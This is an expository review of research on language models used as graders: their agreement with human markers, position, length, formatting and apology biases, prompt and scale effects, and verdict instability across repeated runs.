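*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early comparison. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes for one answer, the other or a tie. GPT-4 compared the same pairs. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human marker 85% of the time, and two human markers agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper concluded that strong graders agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other.

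Those figures leave out ties, and the 85% figure excludes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, and also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to 66% and agreement between people to 63%. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates were much lower.

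Agreement also rose with the difference in strength between the two models, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger (again excluding ties). Developers mostly need graders to compare a new model with a close rival, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, the researchers behind *Reliability without Validity* ran a much larger comparison, with 21 graders from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They used one pairwise prompt and a temperature of 0 throughout. The labels came from three benchmarks:

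- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes, including ties.
- JudgeBench supplied its 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Their labels don't come from people, so this part is not strictly a comparison with human markers.
- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labeled as chosen and the other as rejected.

Eight of the graders show the range of results:

| Grader | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench agreement | RewardBench kappa |
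|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 94.0% | 0.879 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 92.0% | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% | 0.616 |
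| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 65.6% | 0.271 | 85.2% | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 90.1% | 0.798 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it picks the correct answer in only 66% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. MT-Bench tests whether a grader shares people's preferences, and JudgeBench tests whether it can identify the correct answer, often on hard problems. A grader can therefore do well on MT-Bench without being able to check the mathematics in an answer.

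Llama falls from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. The full table of ranks puts Llama's shift at 15 places, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Part of the movement in ranks is probably noise, because the kappas of neighboring graders on MT-Bench differ by an average of 0.006. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.015, though differences between graders are more certain because all of them marked the same pairs. The drop in Llama's kappa on JudgeBench is therefore better evidence than its drop in rank.

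RewardBench also shows how easily kappa can be misleading. The standard software for prompted graders puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "first". With such labels, a grader's observed agreement always equals the agreement expected by chance, so every grader gets a kappa of 0, however good it is. The researchers had to randomize the order to get the values in the table.

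Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of any grader tested, but also the worst position bias, at 0.192. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer when each pair appears in both orders, so a value of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but milder combination, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. These two were exceptions, since six other graders had a reliability above 0.95 on MT-Bench with a position bias below 0.06.

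Harder questions made several graders less consistent. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 12.7% of MT-Bench comparisons and 38.0% of JudgeBench comparisons when the order of the two answers was swapped, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

The study also found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and a grader's verdict, with every value below 0.011 on MT-Bench. But longer answers may also differ in quality, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. Lengthening an answer without improving it is a better test.

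The researchers switched off the graders' reasoning wherever they could, to keep the comparison fair and stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. (The Gemini Pro models kept a small allowance of 128 tokens.) This is the main limitation of the results, because JudgeBench's problems often need working out and some of these models might do much better with reasoning on. The researchers had also predicted that three models built for reasoning would show little position bias, but the prediction failed for two of them. Because their reasoning was off, this is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces the bias.

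### Where the gap between agreement and kappa comes from

The most prominent claim in *Reliability without Validity* is that raw agreement overstates graders' ability on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 percentage points, the difference between its agreement and kappa columns. The paper calls this kappa deflation and attributes it to the correction for chance. According to the paper, chance agreement is about one third when three labels (first answer, second answer and tie) are equally common, so raw agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

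This arithmetic is wrong. With 85% agreement and one third expected by chance, kappa is

(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775.

If the three labels are equally common, the correction for chance explains a gap of about 7.5 points between percentage agreement and kappa. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which is impossible with equally common labels.

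A more likely explanation is that the two columns cover different comparisons. The raw agreement figure excludes those that the human markers called a tie. The kappa seems to include them, although the paper does not state this explicitly. If it does, and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies that graders and people agreed on about 65% of all comparisons. Zheng and colleagues measured almost the same drop for GPT-4 in 2023, from 85% without ties to 66% with them, which gives a kappa of 0.49. They counted ties a little differently, so their result strongly supports this explanation but does not prove it.

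JudgeBench and RewardBench provide another check because their labels contain no ties. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half and the formula reduces to kappa = 2 × agreement − 1. For Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, the predicted kappa is 0.290 and the reported kappa is 0.289. For GPT-5.4, they are 0.624 and 0.606. Most of the other values also lie within 0.05 of the prediction. The worst fit is Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench, with 0.93 predicted and 0.84 reported. Without ties, the correction for chance accounts for most of the gap, though something else may affect a few graders here too.

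The 2026 graders' kappas on MT-Bench are in much the same range as the human markers'. The human markers agreed with each other on 63% to 67% of comparisons when ties counted, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. A kappa of 0.48 therefore doesn't show that a grader is far worse than people, though it looks poor beside an agreement of 85%. Ties are hard for both people and models to predict, perhaps because one person may judge two answers about equal when another finds one slightly better.

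The paper's advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still good, as long as both cover the same answers. The paper also recommends swapping answer positions, repeating each run at least three times and testing on at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. A grader could pass all these checks and still be unassessed for a particular job, because none of them uses answers from that job.

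### How agreement varies with the task

Graders agree most closely with human markers when they match short factual answers to a key. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used GPT-5 to grade such answers and asked one person to mark a sample by the same instructions. GPT-5 and the person agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several acceptable ones. About a third of the smaller models' answers to single-answer questions were wrong. At that rate, 98% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.95, so chance can't explain the result.

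The study reports 100% agreement on a third task, deciding whether a model had asked for clarification of an ambiguous question. This is its weakest evidence that the grader is reliable, because a grader that always answered "no" would have agreed with the person nearly every time. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%.

Longer exam answers are harder to grade. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested models on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Sabiá-4, a Portuguese-language model, marked each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Two people independently applied the same criteria to answers from five models, giving 200 marks each. They agreed on 94.5% of the marks (kappa 0.82). Sabiá-4 agreed with one on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64).

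Sabiá-4 disagreed with the two human markers about twice as often as they disagreed with each other, although the agreement percentages look close. The kappa between the two markers implies that about 80% of the criteria were met, so a grader that credited every criterion would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. Most of Sabiá-4's mistakes were credits for criteria that had not been met.

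Santos and colleagues developed the grader's prompt over several rounds by studying its disagreements with human marks. If those rounds used any of the 200 validation marks, the validation somewhat overstates the grader's agreement with human markers. Sabiá-4 also wrote the criteria, using the official answers, and is one of the 21 models in the benchmark. Santos and colleagues report no sign of leniency toward any model family in the validation, but it had only about 40 marks for each of five models, too few to detect a modest preference.

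A set of physics tasks shows the widest variation. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared up to five graders with human markers at Durham University. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the work in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when their orders are reversed.

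| Task | Grader and human markers |
|---|---|
| Scientific plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| School and textbook questions, official solution supplied | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| University exam questions, no solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Essays, no marking guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Yeadon and colleagues attribute the pattern to how clearly each task defines a good answer. Marking a plot involves simple checks, such as whether the axes are labeled, while marking an essay requires balancing content, argument and style. This explanation is plausible, but the spread of quality also differed between the tasks. In the plotting task, students averaged 64.3 marks out of 70 and AI-generated submissions averaged 40.7, so a marker would get a high rank correlation just by telling the two groups apart. The human marks for the essays were close together, so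 small changes in the marks could change the ranking. The models grading the plots also had the notebook leading up to each plot, which the human markers did not.

The essay results also show why the choice of measure matters. Without examples, the five graders' average mark differed from the average human mark by 13.4 points out of 100. Given five example essays with their human marks, the graders differed by 3.2 points, less than half of the 6.8 points by which the human markers differed from one another. By this measure the graders did better than the human markers, but their rank correlation with the human marks was 0.03. They had learned roughly what mark an essay usually gets, but not which essays were better. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a marker who gave every essay the average mark would have done at least as well.

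On the school and textbook questions, all five graders, working without the official solutions, gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer had the right units and a sensible-looking calculation, but it included only the weight of the water and left out the pressure of the air above it, which made it about seven times too small. When the graders had the official solutions, the number of such cases fell to 2.

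The solutions didn't help with the opposite mistake, as the number of answers that the human markers gave full marks and all five graders gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one such answer, a model calculated that a 100-meter soccer field is 9.361 yards longer than a 100-yard American football field, while the official answer was 9.4 yards. An exact reference can help a grader catch a wrong answer, but it can also make the grader reject a correct one that is written differently.

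### When the human markers disagree

All of these studies use human marks as the standard, but human markers often disagree. If two experts give an answer different marks, a grader has to disagree with at least one of them, so its measured agreement with people may be low even when it has made no mistake.

As with the physicians in HealthBench, the rate at which human markers agree with each other does not limit how often a grader can agree with them. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with the human markers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. If the markers mark badly, matching their rate of agreement is a low standard.

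The physics essays are an extreme case, with an average rank correlation of only 0.05 between pairs of human markers. The researchers compared the graders with the average of five markers, which is more stable than any one marker's score, but a rough calculation suggests that even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with that average. Claude Opus 4.5's correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.39 based on 55 scripts. The graders may well be poor at marking physics essays, but the human marks are too inconsistent to show this.

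Markers disagree for at least two reasons. Some are careless or stricter than others, and averaging the marks of several markers reduces the effect of this. The instructions can also permit more than one reasonable mark, which Luke Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy in a 2025 paper. For example, if doctors must judge whether a reply is "appropriately cautious", one may check that it recommends a check-up and another that it avoids alarming the patient. Averaging their marks produces a number that corresponds to neither interpretation. A better study would let markers record every mark they consider defensible, and count the grader as wrong only when its mark is outside that set.

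Human markers can also be persuaded by the grader. When a marker in the MT-Bench study chose differently from GPT-4, the researchers sometimes showed them GPT-4's judgment. The markers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those changes probably corrected real mistakes, but others may have been deference to a well-written explanation, and the experiment's results can't be used to separate the two. Once a marker has revised a label after reading the grader's judgment, that label is no longer an independent check on the grader.

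Another response to disputed labels is to test whether the grader could replace one of the human markers, rather than whether it is right. Calderon and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, called the alternative annotator test. For each human marker, the test compares how close the grader and that marker come to the other markers' marks on the same answers. It allows the grader a preset margin, but counts a win only if there is statistical evidence for it. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the markers.

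*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to German law exams, where experts are known to disagree. It cites an earlier experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for each exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. In the paper's own study, three reviewers marked each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it, and the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

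The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the average of the three reviewers by 10.8 points. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a fourth reviewer would typically have differed from that average by about 13 points. The grader was therefore about as close to the reviewers as another reviewer would have been, though that is not very close. On whether an answer should pass, the grader had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers.

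On answers written by people, some of them with AI help, the grader won against three of the five reviewers and passed the test. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, and four other graders failed. The researchers caution that each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 answers, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100, and that the 95% interval for the main grader's share of wins runs from 15% to 95%.

The researchers also ran the test using the marks given by each exam task's writer as the standard. The grader again won against three of five reviewers on human-written answers, but against none on model-written answers. All six graders showed the same drop. The small sample may explain some of it, since there were only 15 model-written answers and a grader can fail this test for lack of evidence. But the grader's correlation with the human marks was also lower on model-written answers, at 0.64 compared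 with 0.76 on human-written ones. Agreement with human markers on human work may therefore overstate how well a grader marks models' work.

### Old answers and stronger models

The results of a comparison with human markers apply to the answers in the sample, which are often old. In 2026, researchers were still testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as graders on the MT-Bench answers, which came from six models available in 2023, including LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B. The answers to the physics questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A grader can do well on such answers by catching mistakes that current models rarely make.

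All five graders marked the 13 wrong physics answers as correct because they looked like correct answers, so a majority vote would not have caught them. GPT-3.5, a weak model by 2026 standards, wrote all 13. A stronger model would presumably write fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of them would likely be this hard to detect.

Graders are improving too. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's models went from a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. Graders may be improving faster than models' mistakes are becoming harder to find. But a high score on answers from 2023 or 2024 doesn't show whether they are, because those answers stay fixed while the models that graders mark keep changing.

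To check a grader on a new model's answers, someone has to mark a sample of them and compare the grader's marks with their own. This takes more work as the answers get harder to check. The two Brazilian reviewers only had to apply a list of yes-or-no criteria. But with a long proof or legal argument from a model that rivals the experts, a person reading quickly may miss the same mistakes as the grader, and the two could agree almost perfectly while both are wrong.

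## Experiments that change one feature of the answer or the prompt

Swapping the order of two answers can expose a grader's mistake without a human label, and so can other edits. Suppose a grader gives an answer 7 out of 10, then gives 9 to the same sentences formatted as a bulleted list. If layout shouldn't count, at least one of the two marks is wrong. Repeating the edit on many answers distinguishes bias, where the marks mostly move in one direction, from instability, where they go up about as often as down.

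The method works only if the feature is irrelevant to the quality of the answer. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer can explain more, so experimenters have to show that their edits did not make the answer better or worse. They also need to know how often the mark changes when they edit nothing, or they may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the edit.

### The order of two answers

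Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest edit because it doesn't change the wording of either. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open-weight graders (models whose weights anyone can download) on 100 pairs of answers. Swapping the answers changed 19 verdicts for Qwen3-4B, the least affected grader, and 47 for Qwen3-1.7B, the most affected. Repeating a request in the same order changed no verdicts, so the swap must have caused these changes.

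The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a grader's internal activations which verdicts the swap would change. Given one verdict that would change and one that would not, the classifier told them apart 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%. Running the swap is more reliable and requires one extra call.

Larger graders did much better in *Judging the Judges*, a study of five models by Soumik (2026). Its bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the answer with some feature, minus the share in which it prefers the other answer, so 0 means no bias and 1 means that the grader always prefers the answer with the feature. No grader scored above 0.04 for preferring the answer shown first, and Soumik calls position bias negligible.

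However, the two answers in each of those pairs were identical, and a capable grader can notice this and call a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked graders which of two answers was safer, using both identical answers and answers from different models. With identical answers, GPT-4o showed no preference for either position and GPT-4o Mini showed almost none. With answers from different models, the order of the answers shifted a model's win rate by 15 points when GPT-4o was the grader and 23 points when GPT-4o Mini was. Little position bias on identical answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader will ignore order on a real benchmark.

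### Length

Soumik tested for a length preference with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The table shows these results and those for markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and bullet points.

| Grader | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
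| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three graders preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was about neutral. These figures contradict the paper's list of main claims, which includes a preference for concise answers in all five graders. Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, which is much less likely to be chance. In 25 further pairs, one answer was cut off, and every grader chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The graders can therefore recognize when extra length adds something, but some also reward length that adds nothing.

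These results probably differ from the near-zero correlations between length and verdict in *Reliability without Validity* because the answer pairs were chosen differently. Soumik built pairs in which little besides length could affect the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* used existing pairs, and in most of those one answer is probably better for other reasons, which leaves length with little effect.

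Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs, one answer is clearly better, and the grader always picks it. The better answer is the longer one in half of those pairs. In the other ten pairs, the answers are equally good, and the grader picks the longer one 72% of the time, a score of +0.44 on Soumik's measure. The longer answer then wins 52.2% of all 100 pairs, and the correlation between being longer and winning is only 0.04. The correlation would be even lower if answers in real pairs differed less in length than those in Soumik's pairs.

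A correlation between length and score can also hide a bias. If longer answers tend to be better, an unbiased grader will give them higher scores on average, so a correlation near zero could come from a grader that slightly favors short answers.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured length bias in a third way, by having a language model, Command R, reword answers at greater length while keeping the meaning. Eleven graders then compared each longer version with its original. The net preference ranged from 8 points for the longer version to 25 points against it, and most graders with a preference favored the original. The researchers argue that earlier studies often used longer answers that also contained more information. Their result may not extend beyond safety, though, because a grader might reasonably judge a harmful answer to be worse when it is longer.

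### Formatting

The preference for markdown was the strongest bias Soumik found. Each pair of answers had the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose, and the grader saw each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, which means it chose the markdown version in 88% of pairs if it called no ties.

People may also find markdown easier to read, which would make some preference for it reasonable. Soumik therefore asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. On average they preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53%. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to establish what readers in general prefer, but the gap is large enough that readability probably doesn't explain most of the graders' preference.

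A model that writes in headings and bullet points could therefore beat an equally good rival that writes in paragraphs, so it seems sensible that Arena-Hard 2.0 adjusts for formatting as well as length.

### Apologies and other signals of safety

Language models often refuse dangerous requests with an apology, so a grader can learn to associate apologies with safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested graders on answers that apologize but still comply. In one example, a user asks for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The edited answer apologizes and says that a chatbot cannot respond to this, then supplies the tweets.

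The researchers collected 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. In their first test, the grader compared an answer with an edited copy of that answer, and the correct verdict was a tie. In the second, it compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they edited all of its answers. A positive number means the edit made answers look safer. The table includes a second edit, which added a fake authoritative source.

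| Grader | Apology, against own original | Apology, shift in win rate | Fake source, against own original | Fake source, shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −10 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −4 | −7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −16 | −5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | −19 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | −8 |

When two copies of an answer differed only in an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic copy safer. The same edit moved a model's win rate by only 15 points, because two different answers usually differ in ways that matter more. Comparing copies is therefore a good way to reveal the bias, but it greatly exaggerates the effect on a score. Even so, a 15-point shift could easily change which of two models appears safer.

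Comparing these graders with human markers might not have revealed the problem. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a grader that looks only for apologies will agree with people most of the time. The larger graders in the study usually agreed with people more than the smaller ones from the same family did, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to the edits.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several graders vote. The best jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude and Llama had opposite position biases. It was much less sensitive than most single graders, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. The researchers chose the jurors after seeing their individual results, so a jury picked in advance might do less well. All eleven graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures shouldn't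 be applied to current models.

### Procedures meant to remove bias

Many grader prompts include instructions to be fair. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces one that includes instructions to avoid position bias, ignore the length of the answers and not favor certain assistants' names. Such instructions are easy to add, but a grader that receives them can still be biased.

Soumik compared nine grading procedures, including a minimal prompt as the baseline. The others included swapping the answers, taking a majority vote over several calls, scoring each answer on five criteria and reasoning step by step. One combined procedure asked for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning, ran the prompt with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

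On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the combined procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's by 7.3 points. Soumik reports that these three gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could be chance. With the combined procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. Each agreement figure is uncertain by about 5 points, so the cheaper grader did about as well as the more expensive one.

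Higher agreement doesn't prove that the graders became less biased. Because the human votes include ties, the combined procedure may have gained agreement just by calling more ties on close pairs. Swapping the order of the answers also can't remove a preference for markdown, because a grader that picks the markdown answer in both orders gives a consistent verdict.

### A stricter instruction

Instructions to the grader, unlike order and formatting, should affect the marks. A grader told to be strict ought to give lower marks, so an experimenter needs a standard for deciding when the marks are too low. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used human marks as that standard. Their main data came from a university computer vision exam in which 570 students wrote code and two people independently marked each student's work out of 35. The researchers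 marked the same work with 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, differed from the mean of the two human marks by an average of 1.64 points, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. Because a mean varies less than a single mark, the researchers also compared the model with each person separately. It still differed from them by 0.54 points less than they differed from each other.

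They then added a short preamble to the prompt that described the grader as a harsh teaching assistant and asked for the lowest defensible score on any task that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric. The preamble ended: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of 8 points or more. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average mark of 0.00.

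The large closed models changed much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from 1.86 to 2.75, GPT-5.5's from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. Some of this increase may come from the models following the strict instruction, which the people who set the standard never received. But following the instruction can't explain a zero for everyone, because the human markers gave an average of about 26 points, so much of the students' work clearly deserved credit.

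Further tests showed that the word "harsh" caused little of the increase in error. With "fair" in its place and the other two sentences unchanged, Mistral-Small-24B's error was still 25.05. In three models examined more closely, describing the grader as harsh changed the error by less than 2 points. The ban on partial credit by itself made two of the three stop grading. The request for the lowest defensible score could also increase error substantially, raising Llama-3.1-8B's to 23.45.

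The cause of the failure is unclear. One possible explanation is that the ban contradicts the rubric, which gives partial credit. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers that scored zero had a written explanation that listed partial credit. But removing the detailed breakdown of marks from the prompt, which should have helped if the contradiction were the cause, made the results worse in all five model families tested.

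The researchers repeated the experiment on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, marked out of about 65. This time the preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and seven better. Most of the models had been too generous on this exam, and the instruction to be harsh partly offset that error. A team that tested the preamble only on this exam, with one of those seven models, might have concluded that it improves grading.

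Light fine-tuning largely fixed the problem. The researchers trained five small models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. On answers from students held out from training, the models' errors were between 1.75 and 2.01 on the first exam and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the second, below the human markers' disagreement on both. Before training, the strict preamble raised the error of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 4.06 to 23.81. After training, none of the harsh preambles raised any model's error by more than 0.32.

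This robustness may be a drawback when the mark should change. Chen and colleagues point out that studies of grader bias usually test only edits that should leave the mark unchanged. A teacher who wanted stricter marking might find that the fine-tuned graders hardly respond to the request. They have learned the standard of the people who marked those exams, and teaching them a different one would probably require new examples.

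Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is closer to an irrelevant edit. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two graders ten questions with two versions of the prompt, running each version 20 times. The majority verdict changed between versions in 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and question. But the second version also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the prompts differed in more than wording. Some of the changes may also have been due to chance, since the answers were deliberately close in quality.

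### The marking scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six graders marked consistently out of 5, 10 and 100 on six benchmarks. If a grader formed an opinion first and then converted it into a number, its marks would agree once converted to the same range. The paper measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when sets of marks are identical and falls when they differ in order or in level. Across the three scales, the graders' average was 0.958 on moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench's open-ended answers, where Mistral 7B's figure was 0.479. The graders ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the inconsistency may be variation that would also have appeared on a single scale.

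Twelve graduate students then marked 150 items on all three scales, and the researchers compared their average marks with the graders' average marks:

| Scale | Agreement between graders and people |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a scale of 0 to 5 gives the best agreement overall, though its lead over 0 to 100 is small. The best scale was 0 to 10 for MT-Bench and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. These exceptions are uncertain too, because each benchmark had only 25 items.

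The human markers may partly explain the poor result on the 0 to 10 scale. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six female students and among the graders hardly changed. The graders' agreement with the men also fell more than their agreement with the women. The experiment shows that the scale can affect a comparison with human markers, but it is weaker evidence that the graders themselves mark better out of 5.

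### Asking again without changing anything

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts differed from its majority verdict for the task. Two single runs would disagree more often than that, because either could differ from the majority. The instability was concentrated in a few tasks, and the median rates across tasks were only 4% and 6% for the two graders.

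Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers, so the requests were not quite identical, and some of the changes may be due to position bias. The answers were also close in quality, which made the test harder than many real comparisons. At a temperature of 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Repeating the call and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more consistent. On average, it took 11 calls for the majority to match the 50-call majority with 95% probability. But the paper is wrong to call minority verdicts incorrect. If two answers are equally good, neither choice is right, and if the grader has a bias, a majority vote will reproduce it.

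Newer graders also change their verdicts at a temperature of 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four graders ten times each on Google's cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes mostly averaged out over the benchmark, and the models near the top of its ranking stayed there in every run. With the less stable Claude Sonnet graders, the top three or top five models differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

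Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, report two results that look much worse. They preregistered thresholds for a grader's stability and abandoned their original experiments when the graders failed to meet them. In the first test, a grader saw part or all of the working for each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated how likely each was to be correct. When it repeated the task during the same run, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. In the second test, a grader ranked ten candidates and then received the identical request at least 24 hours later. It gave exactly the same ranking in 78 of 100 cases, and the threshold was 99. The two results can't be compared directly, because the first is a correlation and the second is a count of exact matches.

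The first result reflects the solutions more than the grader. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than one billionth. The estimates moved by a median of only 0.007, but that was enough to reorder solutions that were nearly tied. In the second test, the grader named the same top candidate in 95 of 100 cases and put 98.6% of pairs in the same order. An exact match of all ten places is a very strict requirement that few uses of a grader need.

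In a follow-up, the delay between requests did not matter. Exact matches were about as common on the same day (80.5%) as on different days (80.0%). A likely cause of the mismatches is that providers process many users' requests together in batches, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations and can change the verdict when two choices are nearly tied. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, but it helped only when the server was lightly loaded, and disagreement rose 8.4-fold under heavy load.

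An earlier version of Zhu and Zhang's grader answered A or B, with one letter meaning "correct" and the other "incorrect". When they switched the meanings of the letters, the ranking of solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. Repeating the original request would never have revealed this systematic problem. They now ask with both assignments and average the results, which cancels most of the effect.

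### How often the feature occurs

An experiment that adds an apology to an answer measures how a grader reacts to apologies. It doesn't measure how many real answers contain one, so it can't show how much the bias changes real scores. The win-rate test by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant comes closer to measuring that effect because it uses answers from different models, but it adds the apology to all of one model's answers.

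With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, that edit shifted the win rate by 15 points. Suppose instead that 20% of one model's answers contain an unnecessary apology and 10% of the other's do. If the effect is proportional to the share of answers with an apology, the first model gains about 1.5 points. If both models apologize equally often, the effects roughly cancel out, though many individual verdicts may still be wrong.

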